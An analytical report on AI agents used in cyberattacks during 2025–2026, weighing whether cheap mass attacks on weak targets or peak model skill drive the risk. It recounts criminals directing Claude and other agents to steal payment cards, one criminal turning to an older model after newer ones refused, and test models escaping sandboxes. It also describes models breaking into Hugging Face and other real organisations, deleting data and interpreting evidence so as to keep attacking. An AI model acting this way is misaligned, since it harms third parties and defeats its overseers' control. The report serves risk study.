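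The company's control panel was not a weak target in the usual sense, but it wasn't clearly hardened either, since nobody seems to have stopped an agent that spent hours attacking it. A human criminal would probably have given up sooner and moved on to easier targets. When further attempts take little effort, criminals can also exploit some less obvious flaws. Reuters doesn't say what share of the 100 break-ins needed this kind of work, so we can't tell from this case how much of the campaign's success came from persistence and how much from easy victims.

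### Retailers and payment processors

Fagerland had gone looking for Cairn after Gambit Security, an Israeli company, found it on a criminal's server. According to *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026), that criminal launched 105 attacks over six days in September and compromised at least 27 companies to some degree. The criminal stole at least 600,000 unexpired payment cards from two companies and planted card-stealing code on the websites of five. In one breach, an agent destroyed the victim's data while clearing away its traces.

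The $25 is the cost of one attempt. In the criminal's own records, 101 completed scans cost an average of $25.46 each, ranging from $3.13 to $79.31. If each of the 105 attacks had a different target, about 26% succeeded, and each success would have cost closer to $100. Sela estimates that the criminal spent between $12,000 and $18,000 on models for the whole campaign, which had started in July and hit at least tens of other companies.

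Gambit had to rely partly on the agents' own reports of success, and the criminal had deleted 57 of the 105 attack records. But Gambit found stolen card data on the server and card-stealing code on victims' websites, which matched many of the agents' claims. The count of 27 victims is therefore fairly credible, although some of them may have lost very little.

The criminal directed the campaign with Claude Opus 4.6, after newer models had refused, and ran the Cairn attacks on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Opus 4.6 had done poorly at attacking the Firefox browser but was evidently good enough to help rob retailers. One attack went beyond the simplest break-ins, though. The agents combined a long series of familiar weaknesses and got past a login that required a one-time code.

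A campaign in November targeted businesses that one might expect to be better defended. *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Payment Cards From Three Payment Processors* (Faisal, 2026) describes an investigation of it by the security company SOCRadar. The attacker aimed an open-source hacking agent at 26 payment and affiliate providers and stole 737,793 card numbers from three payment processors. About 400,000 of the cards had not expired.

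Model fees for 24 of the agent's runs came to $75.77, or about $3 each, which covered finding and checking flaws. SOCRadar thinks, with medium confidence, that Cairn agents then took the cards, and the $3 doesn't include their cost. ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026) describes the way in as "nothing exotic". The methods included exploiting the same vulnerability that the operation in The DFIR Report had exploited on a large scale by April, so an organisation with very valuable data can still be a weak target. SOCRadar hadn't seen the cards on sale, so the attacker's profit is unknown.

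Supporters of the peak-skill view could also cite this vulnerability, since someone had to discover it before criminals could use it so widely. But the victims in November had already had many months to install the fix.

### A novice, a ransomware gang and a spying campaign

The security research group OALABS recovered more than 1,000 of an attacker's sessions with Claude Code and OpenAI's equivalent, Codex. Its June 2026 report, *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, described a man who had very little idea of what he was doing. His instructions were often so vague that Claude had to find exposed services, identify possible flaws and write the attack code itself, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* reports that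 he obtained data from at least 14 companies and tried to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency. He also asked Claude to edit his résumé, which gave his full name and location.

This is a clearer case of a beginner gaining ability than the FortiGate campaign, because the agents supplied most of the skill in these break-ins. It is harder to know how many of the 14 companies he could have broken into with ready-made tools. His attempts to make money suggest that breaking in had become easier for him than profiting from it.

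The ransomware gang Aurora already knew how to break into companies. Gambit reported in August that the gang had used Claude Sonnet through Cursor, a programming assistant, against 10 victims between April 8 and May 26. The assistant scouted networks and attempted attacks, but didn't always do what the gang wanted, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations*. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* (2026) counts seven companies, based on Gambit's findings and data that Reuters reviewed.

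CloudSEK, another security company, found more than 20 Aurora targets between April and July. UltraViolet Cyber's *Threat Advisory* reports that the gang gained control over whole networks at 17 of them and that four victims appeared on its extortion site. The counts cover different periods and rely on different evidence, so they don't necessarily conflict. None shows how many victims Aurora would have had without AI.

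In an earlier case that Gambit investigated, a single attacker broke into Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. Claude Code produced and ran about 75% of the commands on the victims' machines, according to TechRadar's *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT in a significant evolution in offensive capability*. The attacker stole 195 million records, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT*. The attacker had 20 custom exploits for 20 publicly catalogued flaws, so evidently someone with no zero-days can do serious harm to a government that is slow to install updates.

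The closest case to the peak-skill view's main concern is a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic attributed it with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Unlike the criminals, these attackers wanted particular victims. The low success rate fits the view that valuable organisations tend to be better defended, but the models of September 2025 were also much weaker than those that criminals could use a year later.

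| Campaign | Scale and model cost | Main weakness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FortiGate, early 2026 | Over 600 devices; cost unknown | Exposed management pages with weak passwords | Stolen login details |
| Cairn, autumn 2026 | Over 100 of 1,200 sites; about $5,000 | Varied, including some subtle flaws | Control of websites; data losses unclear |
| Retailers, September 2026 | At least 27 companies in six days; about $25 per scan | Varied, often several in combination | At least 600,000 cards stolen |
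| Payment processors, November 2026 | Three of 26 lost cards; about $3 per scan | Included a known vulnerability | 737,793 cards stolen |
| Novice, June 2026 | 14 companies; cost unknown | Flaws in exposed services | Stolen data; attempted cryptocurrency theft |
| Aurora, spring and summer 2026 | 7 to 20 or more organisations; cost unknown | Unclear | Ransomware and extortion |
| Spying, September 2025 | A few of about 30; cost unknown | Unclear | Espionage |

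In the cases where it is clear how attackers got in, they mostly used familiar kinds of weakness, and none of these accounts describes a zero-day in a major browser or operating system. The agents' advantage was that they could persistently attack many targets at once, for a few dollars each.

Some criminals do well without using AI to break in. Lawfare describes an extortion group, FulcrumSec, that claims to have breached 25 organisations through exposed passwords, unpatched applications and badly configured storage. The group uses AI afterwards to analyse the stolen data and put more pressure on victims, much as Carlini and colleagues had predicted. But FulcrumSec has been active since about September 2025, while the attacker in Gambit's retail case compromised a similar number of companies in six days. The comparison is rough because the break-ins may have differed greatly in depth and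 FulcrumSec's total is self-reported.

### Attackers who left their servers open

Most of these campaigns became public because the attackers were careless. The FortiGate attacker kept plans and stolen data on a server that anyone could read. Researchers also got their evidence on the Cairn, Aurora and payment-processor campaigns from exposed machines, and the Mexican attacker's conversations with Claude were accessible online. The novice was using a hacked server whose owner happened to know people at OALABS. In a case Palo Alto Networks investigated, the agent exposed the attackers by starting a file server in its home directory.

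Fagerland's findings therefore largely leave out careful attackers. He saw no obvious sign of state-sponsored hacking on the open panels, but he assumed that such groups know how to secure theirs. Most of the AI control panels he found required a login, and he couldn't see who ran those.

Suppose, for example, that 100 careless groups attack weak targets and 100 careful groups attack hardened ones. If researchers discover 40 of the careless groups and two of the careful ones, the careful groups will make up only about 5% of the known cases, despite being half of all attackers. The real proportions are unknown, and skilled hackers aren't always careful with their own servers. But if they are even slightly more careful than unskilled ones, the known cases will make weak targets look more important than they are.

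Some evidence suggests that the bias is only partial. Researchers at Cisco Talos, a security group, studied AI chat logs and coding sessions that hackers had accidentally put online. The logs and sessions came from hackers of all skill levels, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Agents that expose files by mistake may also make it harder for skilled operators to stay hidden.

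The spying campaign, by contrast, came to light because Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its own model. A developer can catch even an attacker who is careful with servers, but only while that attacker uses the developer's service. It can't see what someone does with an open-weight model on private computers.

The reported success rates may also be skewed upward, because a campaign that breaks into 100 companies makes a better report than one that tries 1,000 and fails, and most of the companies that publish these reports sell protection against such attacks. Several of the cases may also be less independent than they seem. Gambit's report led Fagerland to look for Cairn in particular, and both found Chinese-speaking operators who attacked online shops. If one group was behind both campaigns, there are fewer independent examples of cheap mass hacking than reports of it.

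None of this casts much doubt on the break-ins themselves. Agents did get into many companies for tens of dollars each, but the cases are much weaker evidence about what share of AI-assisted attacks hit weak targets. Ordinary breach investigations may find some of the attackers missing from these cases, but an investigator who sees only the victim's machines can't easily tell whether a person or an agent typed the commands.

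## What AI agents broke into when lab tests reached the real internet

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their models had attacked real organisations during tests. When a model attacks somebody during a company's own test, the company has a log of every command and any reasoning the model wrote down as it worked, records that outside investigators usually lack.

In these accidents, a capable model had a goal, many hours to work and an internet connection that its testers had not meant it to have. Nobody had chosen the victims in advance, unlike the targets in a benchmark or the online shops that criminals picked. The route the model took is therefore some evidence of what a strong agent does when it can look for either an easy or a hard way in.

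### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic began its search on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed an accident of its own. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and a week later reported three incidents. In September, it disclosed a fourth, from January 2026, which the first search had missed.

All four incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises that Irregular had built. The testers did not tell the model which systems were off limits. They told it that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left it online.

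| Model | How it came to attack real systems | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Its fictional target shared a name with a real company's website | Took login details, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | Used stolen login details to enter a security company's database |
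| An internal research model | It couldn't reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 others | Broke into one company's web application, then stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It was unable to abort the exercise | Broke into third parties |

The models in the first three incidents used basic techniques, and Anthropic says they did not find or exploit any complex vulnerabilities. The internal research model, for example, read login details from a page a company had left open to the internet and used a well-known attack on the application's database. Yet Anthropic considers this model roughly as capable as Mythos 5, and Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same series, had already solved every Cybench task Anthropic could run. These models had far more skill than the break-ins seem to have required.

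But an attack made up of basic techniques can still be hard to complete. Each run lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours. Mythos 5 had to get past a series of obstacles before it could publish its package. At one point it tried to find money for a service it needed, failed, and found a free alternative. The models of late 2025 often lost their way in long operations, so a weaker model that knew the same techniques might have given up. The incidents therefore don't show that any model with basic hacking knowledge could have done the same.

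The security company's case also shows a limit of internet scans, because a count of systems with weak passwords or old software wouldn't include a victim like this one. Mythos 5 hadn't targeted the company and had no information about it. The company routinely installs new software packages to check them for malware, and its own scanner fetched the malicious one. The public repository's automatic defences limited the damage by removing the package after about an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it.

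Anthropic made contact with two of the first three victims before it published its July report. Neither had noticed anything, so both break-ins would probably be missing from breach statistics if Anthropic hadn't searched its own logs. Two cases are too few to estimate how many break-ins go unnoticed, but they support the suspicion that the statistics undercount easy break-ins.

### What the models believed

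In July, Anthropic explained the attacks largely as a misunderstanding. The models had repeatedly written that the systems they attacked were part of a simulation, and Anthropic accepted that they believed this. It withdrew that explanation in September and said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model had written.

By then, Anthropic had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its attack and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but had little effect on its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed single results from the attack to separate copies of the model, without the earlier history. These copies were much more likely to conclude that a result came from a real system. Anthropic now thinks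 that Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing.

Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, because of the shared name and because the model could reach the company's systems. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was on a copy of the whole internet. It stopped as soon as it realised its mistake, but carried on in most of the reruns.

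This correction affects how much we can learn about real attacks from the incidents. A model that sincerely believed it was in an exercise would expect a planted weakness, and so have good reason to look for an easy way in. Its behaviour might then be a poor guide to how an agent would attack a company it knew was real. In the revised account, Opus 4.7 knew its target was real, Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that its surroundings were real, and both still used basic methods. But both also had an exercise in mind, so the incidents are not a perfect comparison with a deliberate attack.

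The number of accidents like these also depends on how willing a model is to attack, which can differ between models even if the number of weak targets stays the same. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that a model could solve only by going outside its stated limits. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic doubts that these figures carry over to the real world, because before doing anything harmful, the models wrote that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this case.

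### Hugging Face

OpenAI's accident went much further. Over five days in July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that the intrusion had come from one of its model evaluations. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased one, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI later attributed the intrusion mainly to a research model it used only internally.

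The agents combined easy methods with hard ones. They left their test environment with the help of a zero-day. *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*, from eSecurity Planet, reports that they also found publicly exposed login details and used them to get into four accounts at four online services. They only read data in two of the accounts, but used a third for storage and the fourth as a base for further activity.

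The agents used zero-days to get out of the test. They also used them, along with stolen login details, to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers, according to an account of the incident that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*. An agent without the skill to use zero-days might still have got into the four accounts, but it would probably have had much more trouble with the servers.

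The agents ran their own code on 41 of the servers behind Hugging Face's live service and gained full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also obtained login details for live systems and some internal data. By comparison, in the most damaging of the three incidents Anthropic reported in July, Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of company data.

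Unlike the two victims that Anthropic reached, Hugging Face detected the attack itself. Before OpenAI revealed its part, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system was responsible, though it didn't know which model the system used. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Good records evidently let a company trace a fast automated attack, but they didn't prevent the agents from getting deep into Hugging Face's network. OpenAI also had warning signs, and acknowledged in its technical report that some could have led it to respond sooner.

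Among the accidents that developers have described in detail, the attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence for the peak-skill view. It did the most damage, and the agents used flaws that Hugging Face could not have fixed by installing updates on time. It also shows that skilled agents use weak targets too. Exposed login details at other services gave them somewhere to store data and work from while they attacked Hugging Face, a harder target, so carelessness at those services may have made the attack easier.

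### More than 100 notices

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began searching its older records for other cases, working backwards month by month. By September 26, it had notified more than 100 organisations (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026). Four were Australian government bodies (Zahn, *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*). The total may rise because OpenAI has about 50 petabytes, or 50 million gigabytes, of data to search (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity*, 2026).

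An organisation among the 100 might have had an intruder in its systems or only unwanted text on a web page. OpenAI started with cases in which its models might have got around an organisation's security controls, disrupted an online service or otherwise harmed a website. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) lists the kinds of activity OpenAI found, including bypassing access controls, using exposed login details and slipping commands into a system's input. The list also includes "agent spam", when an agent posts material on somebody else's site and leaves the owner to clean it up.

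Most of these methods are familiar, although a broad label such as "bypassing access controls" may not show how much skill an attack took. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it has found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion. If that is still true when the search is finished, there will have been one deep intrusion that involved rare skill and many smaller incidents, most of which did not.

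Other organisations have had similar accidents. Meta has said that its models hacked real systems in tests before release, Axios reports. In late July, the AI Security Institute found that agents in its tests had tried to act against real people and organisations. It counted 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two hacking challenges, according to its report, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Incident Report*. Most came from an agent running on Mythos 5, and a couple from one running on GPT-5.6 Sol, Scientific American reported.

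Every attempt in the institute's tests failed. Mythos 5 had got into a security company's database on another occasion, so the same model can succeed against one real system and fail against others.

### Government websites

The incidents above came from tests of hacking ability or from developers' searches of their own records. Transluce, a non-profit research organisation, and the security company Corridor found other cases in the public records of a security scanning service and a web archive, which agents had used to fetch pages from other sites.

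*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes three attempted hacks in May and June, against a university's digital library, a provider of US public data and an Australian government health agency. The researchers linked two of the attempts to a group of agents that OpenAI has confirmed as its own. The agents had ordinary research tasks, not hacking exercises, and turned to hacking after they failed to get the data by normal means.

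A second report, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), gives two more examples. On June 17, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website. They seem to have been working on a benchmark question about which of four states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students who reported race-related bullying. They also tried a rudimentary attack on the site's database, which failed. The department said it had seen no effect on its services.

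The other agents were looking for Canadian divorce records from 1905 to 1911. They sent 899 requests to the national archives, of which 13 contained attacks that also appear to have failed. Cable and colleagues don't confidently attribute the attacks to OpenAI, although the tactics resembled those of its agents.

A criminal would have no reason to attack a site that hosts century-old divorce records. Florêncio and Herley argue that most weak systems escape harm because attacking them isn't profitable. That doesn't protect them from an agent that is looking for one obscure fact and can add an attack to hundreds of ordinary requests with almost no extra effort. Organisations with nothing worth stealing might therefore face more attacks from badly behaved agents than from criminals, though in these cases the attacks were few and crude.

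The researchers found no evidence in these records that an agent had reached information that wasn't already public. But they could see only what the agents had sent through the two services, so they couldn't rule out successful attacks by other routes. On the day of their first report, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. The public records may therefore be missing some of the successful attacks.

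Agents running on models from other companies, namely MiniMax, Zhipu (the GLM series) and xAI (Grok), also tried to get around registration and bot checks at the US Environmental Protection Agency during benchmark runs, according to a volunteer's report listed in Transluce's *Incident Investigations*. The report didn't establish that any of them succeeded.

### Why the accidents give no success rates

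Some of the published numbers can be mistaken for success rates. In Anthropic's first review, six of 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. The total covers every run in which a model could have obtained internet access, including runs in which the model may never have looked beyond the exercise. The figure is therefore almost no use for estimating how often a model succeeds once it attacks a real system.

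The internal research model may have passed over many systems that it could have entered, because scanning a system isn't the same as trying to break in, and the model stopped soon after its first success. Its search therefore doesn't show that only one system in 9,000 was weak. The criminals who used Cairn got into about one site in 12, but they had picked the sites and wanted their agents to keep going. These differences explain at least part of the gap between the two figures, so the gap can't show which attacker was more skilled.

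The mix of easy and hard methods in the record also partly reflects how carefully the testers set up their exercises. OpenAI's agents worked in an isolated environment and had to exploit a flaw to get out, while Anthropic's models had an open connection and needed no special skill to reach the internet. If every tester had isolated its models properly, the only accidents would have involved models skilled enough to escape.

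The record of accidents is also incomplete, because it depends on which developers searched their logs, how well they searched and what they decided to publish. After Anthropic's first search missed an incident, the company widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found no further cases as severe as the four it already knew about. That makes Anthropic's count fairly reliable for serious incidents, but not every developer has described a search on that scale.

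The incidents are better evidence about how agents choose their methods. When an easy way in led to the goal, or seemed to, even very capable models used it. When OpenAI's agents ran into stronger barriers, they used zero-days as well. Weak systems therefore don't become less important as models improve, because a strong agent will exploit easy weaknesses where it can and use its rarer skills only where it needs them. But an organisation that has fixed all the familiar weaknesses can't count on such an agent to move on to an easier target, as a criminal often would.

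The incidents don't show how much the extra skill helped. An early version of Opus 4.6, an older and weaker model than Mythos 5, also broke into real systems, but the two models had different exercises and came across different victims. A fair comparison would give weaker and stronger models the same targets and the same amount of time.

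## How much a more skilled model adds in controlled tests

Controlled tests allow a fair comparison between weaker and stronger models. If the stronger models mostly get into systems that weaker ones can't, that supports the view that peak skill drives the risk. If they mostly get into easy systems more often and for less money, the number of weak targets matters more. Tests from 2025 and 2026 show both effects, on different kinds of target.

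### Servers with known vulnerabilities

Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, tested 19 models on 300 servers, each with one known vulnerability. From flaws published between 2015 and 2025, they kept the 30 in free software that they could reproduce reliably and that let an attacker run commands on the machine. They put each flawed program on ten servers, five with one other service and five with three. The other services came from a pool of 14 common ones and had no known flaws, so the agent had to work out which service to attack.

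The agent received the server's address and some standard security tools. It had three attempts at each server, with a limit of roughly 40 minutes or 40 steps, and needed to succeed only once.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro did best, getting into 69.3% of the servers with one extra service and 68.7% of those with three. Claude Opus 4.5 was close behind. The weakest model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, got into 12.0% and 10.7%. Gemini 3 Pro, released 14 months after Qwen2.5-72B, got into about six times as many of the same servers with the same tools.

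Skill evidently matters even against weak targets like these servers. A model from 2024 could exploit a few of the well-known flaws, while the best models of late 2025 could exploit most of them. The extra services lowered the success rate by less than three percentage points on average.

The models didn't have to invent much, because their tools included a large collection of ready-made exploits. Gemini 3 Pro used one for a flaw that became public after the model's training data ended. When the best models failed, Luo and colleagues mostly blamed limited tools or clumsy use of them rather than poor reasoning. Better tools might therefore raise the success rate without a better model.

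The 300 servers have only 30 different flaws, each shared by ten servers. A model that can exploit a flaw on one server can probably exploit it on most of the other nine, so a score of 69% amounts to roughly 21 of the 30 flaws. Luo and colleagues treat each server as independent evidence when they calculate margins of error for two of the models, so those margins, about seven percentage points either way, are too narrow.

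The scores would probably be lower on a random sample of outdated servers, since the researchers left out flaws that were hard to reproduce. Allowing three attempts also raises the scores. If all the servers were equally hard, a model that succeeded in a third of its attempts would get into about 70% of them within three attempts. Counting this way is reasonable if an attacker can retry freely, but these servers had no defenders who might have noticed the failed attempts.

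### What a success costs, and what agents overlook

The cloud-security company Wiz worked with Irregular to measure the cost of easier break-ins. Their *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes ten websites, each with a weakness based on a real incident. The weaknesses included a database left open to the internet, a folder that anyone could read and a faulty login check. An experienced human tester first solved all ten to make sure they were fair.

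Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all solved the same nine. Six of these cost less than $1 per success, and the other three cost between $1 and $10. In those three, the models succeeded in 30% to 60% of runs, at about $2 a run:

- at a 30% success rate: $2 ÷ 0.3 ≈ $6.70 per success
- at a 60% success rate: $2 ÷ 0.6 ≈ $3.30 per success

Wiz and Irregular list bounties, the rewards companies pay people who report flaws, for eight of the original weaknesses. The bounties range from $2,000 to $27,500. The agents solved the challenge based on a weakness with an $18,000 bounty for less than $1. The costs don't include building the agent or paying anyone to supervise it, but even at several times the price, a criminal could afford many failed attempts.

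The agents did worse when nobody told them which site to attack. When the testers pointed them at the domain that hosted all the challenges and asked them to find whatever they could, the agents solved fewer than nine, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. The agents jumped from site to site and tried superficial things on each, whereas the human tester concentrated on whatever looked promising.

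The models also missed some very simple weaknesses. In some runs they never found the open folder, because they guessed folder names from their own short lists instead of using a standard tool, and then moved on to more sophisticated attacks. The one challenge that no model solved required looking for passwords in public code.

In a real investigation, Wiz and Irregular asked an agent to find out how an intruder had got into a customer's system. It took about 500 actions over an hour, looking for a complicated flaw, and found nothing. A human investigator found a management page that still accepted its default password in about five minutes. The comparison is a little unfair, because the testers had given the agent three folders to start from and it never looked beyond them. But it shows that a model can know a great deal about hacking and still miss a weak target.

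The models tested date from the middle and end of 2025, and newer ones may search better. The flags also helped the agents, because retrieving one confirmed that an attack had succeeded. Without flags, the agents reported flaws that didn't exist and exaggerated minor ones. An attacker who sent such an agent across the internet would have to pay for the effort wasted on these errors as well as for the search.

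### From advising a novice to doing the work

RAND tested people and then agents on the same tasks. The people ranged from novices to technical users, some with a background in security. They had eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. Most struggled, almost nobody solved the harder tasks, and access to AI made no statistically significant difference.

RAND then gave the tasks to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, with plain instructions that contained no real security knowledge. The agents solved each task in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. RAND concluded that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks that fairly technical people had failed to carry out a year earlier.

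That is plausible, but RAND inferred it without testing novices again. The researchers supervised the agents themselves and stepped in when a program hung. The models were also newer than those in the first study and acted on their own instead of giving advice, and RAND's results can't separate the effects of these two changes. Some of the improvement may have come from no longer needing a person to understand the chatbot's advice and carry it out correctly.

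RAND also saw one model build on another model's progress in the same system, which saved time and money. If this happens in real networks, a company that only partly cleans up after an intrusion may be cheaper to attack the next time.

RAND wants future tests to include active defenders because static tasks are becoming too easy and tests of attackers alone don't measure how much AI helps defenders. RAND admits that tests with defenders are more expensive and that the results depend on how good the defenders are.

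### Web applications and company networks

In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six combinations of a model and an agent program on two sets of tasks. The first set has 110 vulnerabilities, 18 of them zero-days, in 15 real web applications. The second has eight simulated company networks with 156 machines, 113 of which are decoys that play no part in the intended attack.

All six agents did at least slightly better on the network tasks than on the web tasks, even though the networks required them to combine many steps. GPT-5.5 came first in both sets, solving an average of 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. But agents had up to 500 steps for a network and only 150 for a web application, so the scores don't show that moving through a network is easier than getting into one.

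The web score also makes the agents look weaker than they were. Liu and colleagues counted how many of an application's flaws an agent found, but an attacker may need only one. Over three attempts, GPT-5.5 found 31 of the 110 flaws (28%), but it found at least one in 12 of the 15 applications. The second figure matters more to a company that runs one of these applications, although some flaws do little damage by themselves, so the model couldn't necessarily have taken over all 12.

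Finding the flaws was harder than exploiting them. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six interactions away. Telling the agents which pages were vulnerable raised success rates by as much as 22 percentage points. With the most detailed hints, GPT-5.5 solved 33.0% of the web tasks and 46.3% of the network tasks.

In the networks, agents wasted many steps on machines that had no weakness. They also overlooked useful information, such as when they broke into a company's internal wiki but didn't search it for passwords. Wiz and Irregular saw the same difficulty on the open-ended task, in models about half a year newer.

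Some of the networks had antivirus software, and others had a simulated defender that reacted to suspicious activity. When antivirus software deleted an agent's malicious file, the agent could often change the file and get back in. But agents also kept triggering traps and leaving warnings in the logs, which a real security team might have noticed. The defended networks differed from the others in several ways, so we can't tell from their scores how much the defences helped.

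### A network built to resist attack

The strongest evidence that more skill lets a model breach new targets comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI reported that by May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, the weakly defended company network, in 6 of 10 attempts, and another range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

AISI then built Zero Energy, the hardened range that two OpenAI models beat in December. The NCSC helped review its security design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and agents had to gain control of the research department's systems. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model AISI used for comparison, failed every time.

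On Zero Energy, a criminal using GPT-5.6 Sol would have gained nothing from any of these runs, while one using GPT-6 Astra would have broken in every time the test ran to the end.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to succeed, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168. So one new model made it possible to enter the network, and the next cut the cost by about 60%. $168 is still many times the price of the simple web break-ins, but it is very little compared with the value of a company's research.

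AISI reports other limitations besides the missing security team and the head start from a setup error. It had switched off the models' safeguards, and one of Windows' built-in protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The machines had automatic protection, but the network was only partly hardened because nobody was responding to alarms.

A real company might be easier to attack in some other ways, because Zero Energy had no employees who could make mistakes and no forgotten old systems. It also had no cloud services, which most organisations now depend on, so it isn't clear how well the result applies to them.

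### Whether success on easy targets has levelled off

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two generations of model on tasks that range from simple exercises to real products with no planted flaw. The figures are success rates:

| Kind of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks, short tasks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws, short tasks | 85% | 100% |
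| Avoiding detection, short tasks | 51% | 52% |
| Operations with many stages | 27% | 59% |
| Real products, rated easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real products, rated medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real products, rated hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real products, rated elite | 0% | 0% |

The older model already scored near the maximum on the short network tasks. Most of the improvement came on long operations and real products. Irregular used current software and hardware for the real products, and a model might have to discover a zero-day, so even the "easy" ones were much harder than a typical weak target. Irregular says that GPT-6 Astra's successes did not extend to fully hardened targets.

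The difficulty ratings for the real products are only predictions, and they don't seem very accurate, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the products rated hard than on those rated easy. The large gain on the easy products is therefore weak evidence that better models help most with easier targets. A more informative result is that GPT-6 Astra was no better than its predecessor at avoiding detection. A model can become much better at breaking in without becoming harder to notice, which should matter most in monitored networks.

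AISI's tests of single skills show a similar ceiling. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that without AISI's limit on how much text a model could process, success rates would be too high to estimate reliably how long a task the models can handle. On some tasks that AISI rates as expert-level, GPT-5.5 already had an average pass rate of 71.4% in the spring and Claude Opus 4.7 had one of 48.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

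So success has largely levelled off when a tester names the target and the weakness is simple, but it had not on the 300 servers, where the best models of 2025 still failed about three times in ten. Judging by GPT-6 Astra's results on short tasks, newer models would probably get into more of those servers, but how many more is a guess. Agents also had plenty of room to improve at searching a large area for weak points, which an attacker who doesn't care who the victim is needs them to do. Success on harder targets is still rising quickly, with the elite products as the main exception.

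A success rate that has reached 100% can also hide further progress, so later improvements on weak targets may show up only as lower costs. Suppose one model gets into a certain kind of server every time for $5, and its successor does the same for 50 cents. A benchmark would give them the same score, but a criminal with $5,000 could break into 1,000 servers with the first and 10,000 with the second.

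### Cheap and open-weight models

If a cheap model can break into the same weak targets as an expensive one, the newest models add little to the risk those targets face. In the 300-server test, the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking came third, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. In 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

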